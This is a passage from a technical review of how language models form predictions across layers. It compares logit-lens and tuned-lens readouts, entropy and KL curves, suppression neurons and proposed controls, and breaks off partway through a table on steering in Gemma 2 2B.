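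Comparing the tuned lens with the logit lens gives the best support for the last phase. In the middle phase, the tuned lens's top token matches the model's final one at up to about 56% of positions, while the logit lens's top token matches at only 3% to 10%. In the last phase, the logit lens's match rate rises to between 30% and 50%. Much of the late change in logit-lens readouts could therefore be a change in how the model encodes a prediction it already has.

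But a 56% match means that the tuned lens's top token still differs from the model's final token at 44% of positions. Some of these mismatches may occur because an affine map can't decode the answer, and others because the last phase changes it. The figures don't distinguish these cases, so they support late writing but don't show that the final token is always chosen before the last phase. The number of phases also depends partly on the method, which looks for one boundary in each half of the network. Lombardo and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational and that they didn't intervene on the model.

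Deeper models have a longer middle phase, but the last phase takes up nearly the same number of layers at any depth. If that holds generally, someone who wants to decode a vector from just before the last phase should count a fixed number of layers back from the end, because a fixed percentage would cut off too much of a deep model.

### Gathering options first and choosing later

*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* presents evidence that models continue choosing between answers through much of the second half of their layers. The researchers gave four models multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a sentiment task with the answers "positive" and "negative", and two other tasks with fixed options. Each prompt included four solved examples. They used tuned lenses to track the average rank of each option at every layer.

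The valid options rise to the top of the readout in the first half of the network, and the second half determines which one ranks first. On MMLU, Pythia 6.9B's leading letter keeps changing, with some preference for A in the middle layers. On the sentiment task, "positive" has the better average rank until the last layer. These averages can't show when the answer to any particular question settles, but they suggest that a mid-network readout often contains the valid options without a reliable choice between them.

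A patching test checks the two stages without a lens. It copies the vector at the answer position in some layer during a sentiment question, puts it in the same place during an MMLU question, and runs the remaining layers to see whether the model outputs a letter or a sentiment word. With a vector from an early layer, the model still produced one of the letters, so the later layers could still gather the options from the MMLU prompt. With a vector from a later layer, the model answered "positive" or "negative".

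For GPT-2 XL, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 2 7B, the switch happened close to the layer that the tuned lens predicted, which was the earliest layer at which the valid options filled all the top places. For Llama 3 8B, this requirement put the transition later than patching did, because the top sentiment words included "neutral", which wasn't an option, and a lowercase letter sometimes took the place of one of the four MMLU options. This mismatch is a problem for the lens-based estimate more than for the idea of two stages.

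The patching results show when the set of candidate answers becomes fixed, but not when the model chooses one, because both "positive" and "negative" count as sentiment answers regardless of which was right for the original question. The claim that the choice comes late therefore still depends mainly on the tuned-lens ranks. A more direct test could transfer vectors between two MMLU questions with different answers and check at which layer the output starts to follow the transferred vector.

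*The Hard Decision Layer* (Kejriwal, 2026) reports that the ranking of the answer options in a Qwen model stabilizes at layer 25. This would fit a long stage that selects the answer followed by a short one that changes only the confidence, at least for multiple-choice questions.

Answering factual questions also uses much of the network. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* tested facts that the models recalled correctly and recorded the layer at which each answer token first became the top prediction in the tuned-lens readout. Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B both have 32 layers.

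| Answer token | Pythia 6.9B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Only token of a one-token answer | about layer 15 | about layer 20 |
| First token of a longer answer | about layer 25 | about layer 25 |

For three-token answers in Pythia, the first token first reached the top of the predictions at about layer 27 on average, the second at about layer 20 and the third at about layer 12. After "New York", for example, predicting "City" takes little further computation. Words like "the" first reached the top at around layer 5 in both models, and nouns, verbs and adjectives closer to layer 20.

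A lens at layer 20 would therefore often give the wrong first token for a longer fact. These figures are also averages of the first layer at which the token ranks first, and it may lose that rank in a later layer. The pattern was less clear when the models gave a wrong fact, because longer answers did not need more layers than one-token answers in those cases.

### Correct answers that disappear late

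*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* proposes that late layers replace right answers with wrong ones when models count letters, which wouldn't happen if those layers only made a formed answer more definite. The researchers asked Llama, Qwen and Gemma models how often a letter appears in a word, and the correct answer was equally often 1, 2 or 3. Most of the models did little better than guessing, and Qwen2.5-3B nearly always answered 1.

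Linear probes could still recover the right count from the vector at the end of the word with more than 80% accuracy in most layers. At the end of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction, accuracy in Qwen2.5-3B was consistently below 80%. The network therefore contained the information, but some of it may not have reached the end of the prompt.

The researchers used the logit lens on about 100 wrong answers to find where the models lose the correct count. They tracked the probability of the model's eventual answer minus that of the correct one. In Qwen2.5-3B, this gap grew by about 4 percentage points in the second-to-last MLP, 9 in the last layer's attention and 8 in its MLP. In Llama 3.2 3B, nearly all of the late increase came from the last MLP, which added about 7.5 points. Larger and instruction-tuned models had a similar pattern.

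A growing gap between the probabilities of a wrong answer and the right one doesn't show that the right answer was ever ahead. Suppose the logits for the counts 1, 2 and 3 are (2, 1, 0) and the right count is 2. If a late layer doubles the logits, the gap between the probabilities of 1 and 2 grows from 0.42 to 0.75, and the probability of 2 falls from 0.24 to 0.12. The order of the answers hasn't changed, so the late layers may only have sharpened a distribution that already favored the wrong answer.

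Selecting wrong answers also guarantees that the gap is positive at the end. Interventions provide some evidence. Restoring the normal activation of one attention head in Qwen's last layer in an altered prompt reduced the model's preference for the correct count. A more direct test would be to remove the suspected late components and see whether the model counts better.

In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave models text-classification prompts with up to 40 solved examples, all labeled wrong in a consistent way that a model could learn to imitate. In GPT-J, an open model with 28 layers, accuracy at each layer was similar with correctly and incorrectly labeled examples up to about layer 13, then diverged on nearly every dataset. With incorrect labels, accuracy fell in the later layers, an effect they call overthinking.

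They then removed the later layers, or only their attention heads or MLPs. The table lists average accuracy over 14 datasets when the examples have wrong labels:

| Model | Full model | No late attention | No late MLPs | No late layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 37.4% | 47.6% | 38.0% | 47.7% |
| GPT-2 XL | 42.0% | 46.1% | 42.9% | 44.6% |
| GPT-NeoX | 45.2% | 44.4% | 44.8% | 46.1% |

Removing every layer after a given one is the same as decoding that layer with the logit lens, so in GPT-J an early readout was right more often than the model itself. Most of the benefit came from removing attention. With correct examples, removing GPT-J's late layers lowered accuracy only from 65.5% to 64.0%. The benefit was smaller in GPT-2 XL, and for GPT-NeoX the differences are within the standard error of about 1.5 points. (The paper calls its measure "calibrated accuracy", but this refers to a correction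 for the model's preference for certain labels, not to whether confidence matches accuracy.)

Halawi and colleagues traced part of the effect to late attention heads that attend to similar earlier examples and copy their labels. Removing five of these heads reduced the accuracy gap between prompts with correct and incorrect examples by 39% on average. These heads bring in information from other positions, so they add new content even under the strictest definition.

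"Late" in this experiment means everything after layer 16 of 28 in GPT-J, which is more than 40% of the network. The results rule out the claim that the second half of a model only sharpens, but they provide little evidence about its last two or three layers.

### Does predictive information peak before the end?

*The Generalization Ridge* (Chang, Deng and Chen, 2025) estimates how much information each layer's vector carries about the correct next token by comparing the similarities between vectors from different inputs with the similarities between the embeddings of the correct tokens. It reports that this information peaks before the final layers and then declines.

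They tested GPT-2 Small on number sequences that increase by a fixed step and wrap around at 13, after fine-tuning it on such sequences. They also tested sequences that wrap around at other numbers. The accuracy figures come from stopping the model after each layer:

| Layer | Estimated information | Accuracy, wrapping at 13 | Accuracy, other sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.294 | 0.6% | 42.0% |
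| 10 | 0.330 | 72.9% | 56.9% |
| 11 | 0.330 | 100% | 42.9% |
| 12 | 0.150 | 100% | 41.4% |

The information estimate falls by more than half in the last layer, but this is poor evidence that the layer loses the answer, because the accuracies barely change. On the familiar sequences, layer 12 gives the right answer every time, so its vector must still fully identify the answer. The estimate depends on distances between vectors, and it may have fallen because the last layer rearranges them.

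Between layers 10 and 11, accuracy rises by 27 points on familiar sequences and falls by 14 on the others, so layer 11 changes the top token in many cases. Correcting drift could explain some of the gain, but it explains the loss less naturally.

Chang and colleagues also gave each layer an adjustable multiplier and trained only these, leaving the model's weights frozen. Training on familiar sequences produced larger multipliers for the last layers than training on unfamiliar ones. This intervention is evidence that late layers contribute something specific to the training data, and it doesn't depend on the information estimate. However, most of these experiments used small models fine-tuned on narrow tasks, and general-purpose models may behave differently.

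### Suppression can make the choice

A late layer can sharpen the distribution and determine the top token in the same operation. If the first two of three tokens are tied, with logits of (2, 2, 0), and a late neuron lowers the second logit by 2, the logits become (2, 0, 0). The first token's probability rises from 0.47 to 0.79, and it becomes the sole top prediction because the neuron suppressed the token it was tied with.

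Similarly, once a model has gathered the options for a multiple-choice question, it could select one of four letters by suppressing the other three. The suppression neurons near the end of the network therefore aren't evidence against the model choosing its answer late.

Geva and colleagues found that in most of the network, a token becomes the top prediction mainly because MLP neurons promote it. They examined the 10 neurons that contributed most to each MLP's output. In GPT-2, these neurons on average clearly raised the scores of tokens that took first place and kept it, and had almost no net effect on the tokens that lost it. Those tokens fell behind mostly because the neurons promoted other tokens. In the last two layers, however, some of the strongest neurons lowered the top token's score. The comparison of winning tokens also leaves out the last layer, where suppression might matter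 most.

*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports that the losing token at a position still has tens of components promoting it and keeps most of the boost they give it. The outcome then depends on the margin between the candidates. A neuron that lowers the leading token's logit by 1 changes the answer only if that token leads by less than 1.

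## Evidence from the logit lens

If late layers only sharpen a prediction, readouts from earlier layers should usually have the same top token as the final output but assign it a lower probability. Researchers have looked for this pattern by decoding every layer with the logit lens and plotting the readout's entropy and its KL divergence from the final output against depth. Both typically fall through the second half of the network, but some of the fall comes from the lens rather than the model. In a few models, the lens gives mostly uninformative readouts until near the final layer.

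### Entropy and KL divergence across depth

Lad and colleagues found that the readout's entropy stays high through the early and middle layers and then declines steadily from about the midpoint. The KL divergence starts to fall around the same depth and, in some models, falls faster in the last tenth of the layers.

Their 2025 revision describes the divergence as "low" throughout the early and middle layers. This is apparently a slip for "high", because the paper goes on to describe it as falling from the middle layers onward. It is also hard to square with the high entropy. If a readout $u$ gives all $V$ tokens the same probability, its divergence from the final output $p$ is

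$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,u) = \log_2 V - H(p)$$

A nearly flat readout can't be close to a much sharper final output. With GPT-2's vocabulary and a final output with 4 bits of entropy, the KL divergence of the final output from a uniform readout is 11.6 bits.

The same researchers also trained linear probes to detect whether a word such as "bank" has the same meaning in two sentences. The probes did best in the middle layers, where the lens's entropy was still high. Lad and colleagues infer that the model already represents the meaning in those layers but hasn't yet used it to predict the next token. That may be right, but the comparison favors the probes. Each layer has its own probe, which can learn the directions that layer uses, while the logit lens applies the last layer's directions to every layer. High entropy in the middle layers could mean that there is no prediction yet or that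 the lens can't decode it.

In Llama 3.1 70B, Csordás and colleagues found a similar turning point. On their 10 math problems, the KL divergence starts to fall around the middle of the network, at about the depth where the layers begin to write less relative to the residual stream.

The early part of the entropy curve varies more between models. *Entropy-Lens* (Ali, Caso and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 models from the GPT, Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 100 million to 9 billion parameters. GPT models start with high entropy and sharpen gradually, while Llama models start with low entropy, rise to a long plateau of high entropy and sharpen only at the end. Within a family, the curves line up well when plotted against relative depth.

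Ali and colleagues interpret a rise in entropy as the model adding candidate tokens, and a fall as the model discarding them. To support this, they counted how many tokens it takes to reach 60% of the readout's probability. In four Llama and Gemma models, changes in this count had a rank correlation of 0.74 to 0.88 with changes in entropy. But both measures come from the same readout, so the correlation shows only that entropy is a reasonable measure of how many candidates the lens produces, not that the model is considering them. Llama's low entropy at the start is a reason to doubt that it is, since the first layers have had little chance to use the context and shouldn't be able to predict most tokens confidently.

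### Recent open models

*Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (Hu, 2026) applies the logit lens to six open models with 7 to 21 billion parameters, including Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B. Entropy again rises and then falls, with the main drop around the middle of the network, before the top token settles.

In five of the six models, more than half the tokens settle in the last quarter of the layers. The share is 85% in gpt-oss-20B. After the 20th of its 24 layers, the readout's top token still differs from the final one at about half the positions. Llama 3.1 8B, the only model with no training after pretraining, has the lowest share, at 33%.

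Here the readout becomes concentrated before its top token changes. This fits poorly with the sharpening account, on which the top token should settle before confidence rises.

This result is weakened by Hu's entropy measure, which keeps only the 256 most likely tokens at each layer and rescales their probabilities to sum to 1. Suppose a readout gives one token a probability of 0.1 and spreads the rest evenly over 100,000 others. Its full entropy is 15.4 bits, but its truncated entropy is only 0.3 bits, because nearly all of the uncertainty is in the dropped tokens. Real readouts are less extreme, but some of the mid-network drop could come from a single token becoming more likely than the others while most of the probability stays widely spread. Computing entropy over the full vocabulary would show whether it does.

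Hu always took the most likely next token and gave the models raw text without a chat format, which made some of them repeat themselves. In one run of 2,048 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B used only 45 distinct ones. Repeated text is easy to predict, so this may be one reason Llama's tokens settled earlier.

### The late rise in Pythia

In the first version of their paper, Lad and colleagues report that entropy rises again in the final layers of some Pythia models. The revised version reports that entropy generally falls near the end, which allows for exceptions. The last stage of a network can therefore flatten a prediction as well as sharpen it.

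The last point on an entropy curve is exact because the logit lens at the last layer gives the model's own output, so any distortion is in the earlier points. A late rise in entropy means the readout shortly before the last layer was more confident than the model's output. Whatever the cause, anyone who used that earlier readout to estimate the model's confidence would overestimate it.

The reason Pythia's readout becomes less confident at the end matters for the sharpening account. Pythia may really lower its confidence, perhaps through the entropy and token-frequency neurons that Stolfo and colleagues found in it. Alternatively, the lens may have misread the state before the last layer and made the prediction look too confident. Pythia is sensitive to swapping its last two layers, so at least one of them does something specialized, which could include moving the prediction into directions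 that the unembedding uses. Removing the entropy neurons and checking whether the drop in confidence disappears would help decide between these explanations.

### Models that the lens misreads

Belrose and colleagues found that in more than half the layers of BLOOM 560M and OPT 125M, the logit lens's top token is often the input token, the one the model has just read. In BLOOM, the lens gives that token a very high probability at many layers and positions.

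A likely explanation is that the residual stream starts as the input token's embedding, and each model uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens. A vector that is still mostly the embedding will then decode to the input token. GPT-2 also uses one matrix for both steps and has much less of a problem, so sharing the matrix can't be the whole explanation.

These failures affect entropy curves in particular. A readout that puts nearly all its probability on the input token has very low entropy, even though it contains almost no information about the next token. As later layers add to the residual stream, the input token's probability falls and the entropy rises. This would look like the model adding candidates, and it might explain some of the low starting entropy in the Llama models. A researcher could test this by checking how often the top token in early layers is the input token.

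GPT-Neo is another difficult case. When the logit lens failed on these models, nostalgebraist tried passing each intermediate vector through the model's last layer before decoding it, but this helped only partly. In an example from GPT-Neo-2.7B, which has 32 layers, Belrose and colleagues could not get interpretable predictions from the logit lens before layer 21.

### How biased the readouts are

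A lens can also be wrong in a more systematic way, by giving certain tokens too much or too little probability across all kinds of text. Belrose and colleagues measured this by averaging the distributions over a dataset before comparing them. If $P$ is the average final output and $Q_\ell$ is the average readout at layer $\ell$, then

$$\text{bias}_\ell = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q_\ell)$$

When the last layer is kept in the lens, the bias in GPT-Neo-2.7B is about 4 to 5 bits in most layers and disappears only at the end of the network. For comparison, the same measure between the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B is 0.0068 bits, although Pythia 12B is about 75 times as large.

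Belrose and colleagues argue that with a bias this large, we can't treat successive readouts as a rational agent's beliefs responding to evidence, because such beliefs shouldn't change in a predictable direction. If the lens gives "the" an average probability of 1% and the final output gives it 4%, we can predict without seeing the text that "the" will tend to gain probability in later layers.

The bias also limits how low the KL curve can go. KL divergence is convex, so averaging the distributions first can only reduce it:

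$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q_\ell)\bigr] \;\ge\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q_\ell)$$

In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the average gap to the final output is therefore at least 4 bits. The bias can come from representation drift or from late layers that raise or lower the probabilities of the same tokens on all texts. It can't come from missing information, because an ideal lens has no bias. When the bias disappears at the end of the network, the KL curve can drop, and the drop could look like sudden late refinement.

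*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* confirms that the problem extends beyond GPT-Neo to Pythia 6.9B, where early logit-lens readouts give frequent tokens far too little probability.

Another sign of distortion is how much the readouts change from one layer to the next. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) treats each layer's logit-lens readout as a separate language model and compares neighboring layers in 50 models. The median divergence between neighboring layers is 3.0 bits per byte of text (standard deviation 13), compared with 2.2 between models of different types and 0.40 between a model and its fine-tuned version. It seems unlikely that adding a single layer usually changes the prediction more than switching to a different type of model does, so many of these readouts are probably poor decodings.

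Drift may also account for some of the late acceleration in the KL curve. Belrose and colleagues compared the residual stream's covariance, which describes how its entries vary together, at different layers. In Pythia 12B, the covariance changed gradually with depth once they had removed two entries whose extremely high variance would have dominated the comparison. The covariance often changes sharply at the final layer. If the last layers mainly re-encode predictions, as Lombardo and colleagues propose, readouts will approach the final output quickly there.

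### Why an entropy curve fits several explanations

Entropy depends on the sizes of the probabilities and not on which tokens they belong to. The same curve can therefore come from quite different processes. Suppose the final output gives three tokens probabilities of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), and consider how an earlier readout could have had an entropy of 1.5 bits:

| What the later layers do | Early readout | Entropy, early to final | KL divergence from the final output |
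|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthen the evidence for the first token | (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) | 1.5 to 0.92 bits | 0.28 bits |
| Move existing evidence into directions the unembedding uses | (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) | 1.5 to 0.92 bits | 0.28 bits |
| Change the answer | (0.25, 0.5, 0.25) | 1.5 to 0.92 bits | 0.98 bits |

Under drift, the early vector already contains all the evidence for the first token, but only a third of it is in directions that the unembedding uses. The lens therefore gives log-odds of 0.69, compared with 2.08 at the final output. A model that had computed only a third of the evidence by that point would produce the same readout.

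The KL divergence and a simple check of the top token can each identify the case in which the answer changes. But no measure calculated from these two distributions can separate sharpening from drift, because the distributions are the same in both cases. We would expect the entropy and KL curves to fall together under either one.

### Ranks instead of probabilities

Researchers can reduce this ambiguity with a few controls. One already in wide use is to compare ranks, which changes of scale don't affect.

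Csordás and colleagues counted how many of the lens's top five tokens are also in the model's final top five. In Llama 3.1 70B, this overlap rises sharply from the middle of the network, over the same layers in which the KL divergence falls. Rescaling alone therefore can't explain the falling divergence. Either the later layers change the leading candidates, or the lens misorders them in the middle of the network. Csordás and colleagues describe the second half of the network as refining the distribution, but by this measure the refinement also changes which tokens rank highest. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* makes both measurements on Qwen 2.5 models, including versions trained for long reasoning.

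Protein models come closer to what the sharpening account predicts. Siji and colleagues found that the top prediction often agrees with the final one from early on and stays fairly stable, while the KL divergence falls clearly only toward the later layers. They conclude that the later layers mainly adjust confidence. This is weak evidence about text models, however, because a protein model chooses among about 20 common amino acids, so its early readout can match the final choice by chance far more often than that of a model choosing among 100,000 tokens.

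Ranks don't correct for drift, so Hu's late settling layers, for example, could reflect either late decisions or early misreadings.

### One temperature per layer

A second control is to fit a single number, $\beta_\ell$, that multiplies all of a layer's logits and brings its readouts as close as possible to the final outputs:

$$\beta_\ell = \arg\min_{\beta>0}\; \mathbb{E}\bigl[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(p\,\|\,\text{softmax}(\beta z_\ell)\bigr)\bigr]$$

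Here $z_\ell$ are the lens's logits. This is temperature scaling, a standard way to adjust a classifier's confidence. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) notes that it never changes the classifier's accuracy. A scale error shared by all readouts at that layer can't explain any divergence that remains after the fit.

In the table's examples of sharpening and drift, a multiplier of 3 removes the gap. When the answer changes, the gap is 0.98 bits. Positive multipliers reduce it most as they approach zero, but still leave 0.66 bits.

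In models with RMSNorm, a further test would be to fit a separate multiplier at each position and compare it with $c$, the early vector's length divided by the final one's. If the later layers only remove content that the unembedding ignores, the multiplier equals $c$. In the earlier example of a vector with 3 useful units and 4 ignored ones, the multiplier is 1.67 whether the later layers remove the 4 ignored units or move them into the useful direction, but $c$ is 1.67 in the first case and 0.71 in the second. A multiplier well above $c$ therefore shows that the later layers wrote to directions the unembedding uses, but not whether they moved old evidence there or added new evidence.

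No published study seems to fit temperatures to logit-lens readouts in either way. Fitting one temperature per layer would take little compute and no labeled data.

### Removing late suppression neurons

The most direct control would be to decode a layer just before the suppression neurons become common, replace those neurons' activations with their averages, and recompute the final output. The early readout would stay the same because the neurons come after it. If suppression causes much of the gap, the new output should be closer to the readout than the original output was. Replacing the activations of an equal number of other neurons in the same layers would show whether the effect is specific to suppression.

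Nobody seems to have done this experiment either. Stolfo and colleagues came closest by removing entropy neurons and measuring the effect on the final output, but they didn't test how much of the gap between earlier readouts and the final output those neurons explain. Pythia and GPT-2 would be good models to start with because their neurons have no gates, which makes the label "suppression" meaningful. Experiments on Pythia could also test whether the same neurons cause its late rise in entropy.

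A less invasive option is to decode at more points within each layer. *TriLens* (2026), a method for detecting false statements by language models, applies the logit lens separately to the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream at every layer. In principle, this could help show whether a late change in entropy comes from attention or the MLP. But the final norm rescales each of these vectors to about the same size, so an MLP output that barely changes the stream can give as confident a readout as one that dominates it. Decoding the residual stream just before and after each MLP would avoid this problem, because the difference between the two readouts depends on how much the MLP adds.

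## Evidence from the tuned lens

The tuned lens can correct much of the drift that distorts logit-lens readouts. But researchers fit it to the model's final output, which already reflects any late sharpening, so the lens can also learn to reproduce the effects of the late layers.

### Training the lens

The tuned lens multiplies $h_\ell$ by a trainable matrix $A_\ell$ and adds a trainable vector $b_\ell$ before decoding the result. Belrose and colleagues added the matrix to correct for drift between layers. For example, a few entries of the residual stream have extremely high variance in some layers but not in others.

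To train the lens for one layer, the researchers run text through the frozen model and record $h_\ell$ and the final distribution at each position. Gradient descent adjusts $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to reduce the loss, which is the average KL divergence between the final distribution and the readout. $A_\ell$ starts as the identity and $b_\ell$ as zero, so the tuned lens is exactly the logit lens before training.

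For most models, the researchers trained and evaluated the lenses on separate parts of the validation set from the model's own pretraining data. BLOOM and GPT-2 have no public validation set, so the researchers used the Pile's. Training took 250 steps of 262,144 tokens each, or about 66 million tokens. Training a full set of lenses takes less than an hour on a machine with eight GPUs.

The tuned lens keeps the model's unembedding, so it has far fewer parameters to train than a new unembedding would. For the largest GPT-2, $A_\ell$ has 1,600 × 1,600 entries, or about 2.6 million, while a new unembedding would have about 80 million per layer. Belrose and colleagues found that training a new unembedding required more steps and larger batches, and often ended with worse perplexity.

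### Gains over the logit lens

The researchers evaluated each model on 16.4 million tokens. In the Pythia models and GPT-NeoX-20B, the tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens at every depth, and its results varied less between separately trained models. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens had a bias of 4 to 5 bits in most layers, and the tuned lens had much less. The tuned lens also produced interpretable predictions well before layer 21, where the logit lens first did. The match rates that Lombardo and colleagues measured in the middle layers of newer models fit the same pattern.

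Belrose and colleagues compared the logit lens and the tuned lens on BLOOM 560M, both with and without passing the intermediate vector through the model's last layer before decoding. The tuned lens had much lower perplexity in both cases. Its advantage can't come only from imitating the last layer, because it remained when both lenses included that layer.

### Transfer to other layers and models

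A lens trained on one layer usually works on nearby layers too. In Pythia 12B, using a lens on a layer next to the one it was trained on usually raised the cross-entropy loss only slightly. The increase was smaller when the two layers' covariances were more alike (a rank correlation of −0.78), which supports the view that representations drift gradually. Transfer was worse from layers with the high-variance entries to layers without them than in the opposite direction.

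Lenses also transfer to fine-tuned models. Vicuna 13B is a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA 13B. Belrose and colleagues decoded Vicuna using its own unembedding and the matrices and vectors they had trained on LLaMA. On a dataset of conversations, this lens did about as well as one trained on Vicuna. On text like LLaMA's training data, its divergence from Vicuna's output was at most 0.3 bits per byte higher. English tokens are often about four bytes long, so this is roughly 1.2 bits per token, which is too much to ignore in a study of confidence.

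### Do the lens and the model use the same directions?

A lens could match the final output by using features that merely accompany a prediction and that the later layers never use. Belrose and colleagues tested for this by searching for the direction $v$ in the residual stream whose removal changes the lens's readout most:

$$\sigma(v) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(f(h)\,\|\,f(r(h,v))\bigr)\bigr]$$

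Here $f$ is the lens, and $r(h,v)$ is the vector $h$ with its component along $v$ replaced by that component's average over the dataset. They then looked for the most influential direction perpendicular to the first, and so on. Finally, they removed each direction in the model itself and measured the change in the model's output.

At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the effect of removing a direction on the lens and its effect on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89. No direction had a large effect on the lens but only a small one on the model. Even the directions that barely affected the lens changed the model's output by at least 0.002 bits. Attention may explain some of the model's extra sensitivity, because the researchers removed each direction at every position at once, while the lens decodes one position at a time.

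In a second test, on Pythia 160M, the researchers checked whether changing the vector affects the lens readout and the model's final output in the same way. At one position, they replaced the part of the vector in the lens's 10 most influential directions with the same part from an unrelated text. They then compared the resulting changes in log-probability in the readout and the final output, using what amounts to a correlation that gives likely tokens more weight. This correlation rose with depth and was somewhat higher for the tuned lens than for the logit lens at every layer.

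Neither test checks the lens's confidence, because neither kind of correlation depends on scale. A lens whose log-probabilities always changed half as much as the model's could get a perfect score on both.

### Showing an answer before the model has formed it

Belrose and colleagues trained the lens to match the model's output so that training wouldn't reward the lens for learning things the model hasn't learned. But the lens can still learn what the later layers do. For each vector, the best possible lens gives the average final output over the contexts that share that vector, whether or not any layer has computed that output yet.

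Even though a tuned lens is only an affine map, it can predict an answer before the model has computed it. Suppose a model has to complete "The currency of the country whose capital is Tokyo is the". In the middle layers, its vector contains one feature for Japan and another for currency, and a later layer combines them into "yen". In the trained lens, the Japan feature adds 2 to the logits of "yen" and "Tokyo", and the currency feature adds 2 to the logits of "yen" and "dollar". The logits of "yen", "Tokyo" and "dollar" are then (4, 2, 2), and the readout gives "yen" a probability of 0.79. The lens gets this result by adding the two features' contributions, which the model itself hasn't yet combined.

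The causal tests can't detect when the lens shows an answer several layers too early. Removing the Japan feature would make "yen" less likely in both the readout and the model's output, so the lens would still pass.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a July 2026 Anthropic paper that mostly studies Claude Sonnet 4.5, presents evidence that this happens. The researchers found that when a prompt requires an intermediate step that the model doesn't write out, the tuned lens tends to "skip ahead" to the output. They consider it less useful than the logit lens for studying internal computation. In one of the paper's prompts, the model has to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying an unrelated sentence. Its next token belongs to that sentence, so a lens trained to match the output isn't rewarded for showing 9 or 7.

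*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a large survey (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), also reports that the tuned lens skips intermediate computation more than the logit lens does, but it cites the Anthropic paper for this, so it isn't independent evidence. Barez and colleagues add that the tuned lens is designed to find what a model is likely to predict, which may differ from what the model is computing at a given layer.

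The same objection applies to confidence. In an earlier example, a late layer suppressed the runner-up and raised the top probability from 0.74 to 0.91. If the layer did this on every text, a tuned lens could learn the effect and give 0.91 at a layer before the suppression. Someone who saw no gap between that readout and the final output might conclude that the late layers do nothing. A small gap is therefore weak evidence that the last layers do nothing, but a large gap is better evidence that they matter, because it remains even though the lens can learn any late effect that an affine map can predict.

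The tuned lens can still disagree with the model's output. Belrose and colleagues used it to repeat Halawi and colleagues' experiment with wrongly labeled examples on BLOOM 560M and two GPT-Neo models, for which the logit lens works poorly. On a task about the relationship between two sentences, the lens's accuracy peaked in an early layer and fell to chance at the last one. Prompts like these are probably rare in the lens's training text, so it may have learned to predict the output that usually follows from such vectors, which differs from what the late layers produced here.

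### Why early readouts name common words

The two lenses give nearly opposite results for the earliest layers. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* used Wikipedia passages cut off at random points and recorded the top token in the tuned-lens readout at each layer. In Pythia 6.9B, more than 75% of the first layer's top tokens were among the ten most common tokens in Wikipedia, compared with about a third of the model's final predictions. About 80% of those early top tokens differed from the model's final prediction. With the logit lens, most of the early top tokens were outside the thousand most common.

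The researchers conclude that the model itself starts with statistical guesses. Early layers have gathered little context, so a common word is the best guess. But training the lens can produce the same pattern. When a vector contains little information about the final output, the lens can reduce its loss by giving every token roughly its average probability. In that case the common words come from the lens, and the model may not have made any guess.

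The researchers ran two controls to check whether the lens causes the pattern. In the first, they averaged each token's probability over all the passages, in the readouts and in the final output. The tuned lens's averages matched the final ones in Pythia 6.9B, but the logit lens's did not. This shows that the tuned lens doesn't inflate common tokens overall.

A lens that ignored its input could still match the model's average probability for each token, so a match doesn't rule out a lack of information. Suppose the model gives "the" a probability of 40% at one position in ten and zero everywhere else, for an average of 4%, and no other token has a higher average. A lens with no information would give "the" 4% at every position. Its average would be exactly right, but its top token would be "the" at every position, while the model's top token could be "the" at no more than a tenth of them.

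The second control tested whether common tokens dominate because they contribute most to the KL loss. The researchers reduced the contribution of "the" by a factor of 1,000, to about that of a token outside the hundred most common, and retrained the lens for Pythia 6.9B. "The" was still the second most frequent top token in early layers.

This is better evidence than the first control, and it is somewhat surprising. If a weight $w_v$ multiplies each token's term in the loss, the best unrestricted readout is

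$$q(v) = \frac{w_v\,\bar p(v)}{\sum_u w_u\,\bar p(u)}$$

where $\bar p$ is the average final output given the vector. With a weight of 1/1,000, a probability of 4% for "the" would fall to about 0.004%, and it should almost never rank first. Since it often did, the retrained lens can't have been close to this optimum, if the researchers applied the weight in this way.

The researchers' explanation is that early vectors really do contain a prediction of "the". Another is that the lens learned to raise common tokens in general. The other nine most common tokens kept their full weight, and if their unembedding vectors share a direction with that of "the", a fixed $b_\ell$ that raises them would also raise "the". Reducing the weight of all the common tokens together would help distinguish between these explanations.

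The researchers also argue that all the lenses are trained with the same loss, so a bias from the loss should appear at every layer, but common tokens dominate only in the early layers. This is a reasonable argument against a fixed bias. However, a lack of information in the early vectors would also produce this pattern, since later vectors contain more information about the final output.

The controls make a simple training bias less likely, but they don't show whether the guess comes from the model or the lens. The high revision rate doesn't show this either, because if "the" ranks first with a probability of 4%, a different final token doesn't mean that the model reversed a decision.

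Experiments on the model itself could provide stronger evidence. If early layers really promote "the", later layers have to cancel or outweigh that effect whenever another word is correct. Researchers could look for the components that do this.

### Choosing a layer to steer

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) compared the lenses as tools for choosing which layer to steer. Like Haim and McNamee, Billa added differences between average vectors to the residual stream, here the average for prompts with a particular answer minus the average for other prompts. How well such a steering vector works depends heavily on the layer. Billa tested whether it works well at the layer where a lens's top token is most often the correct answer.

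The table gives the results for Gemma 2 2B, whose layers run from 0 to 25. The percentages compare the steering effect at the chosen layer with the effect at the best layer, which Billa found by trying every layer.

| Type of prompt | Best layer | Logit lens's choice | Effect | Tuned lens's choice | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analogy | 24 | 24 | 100% | 21 | 8% |
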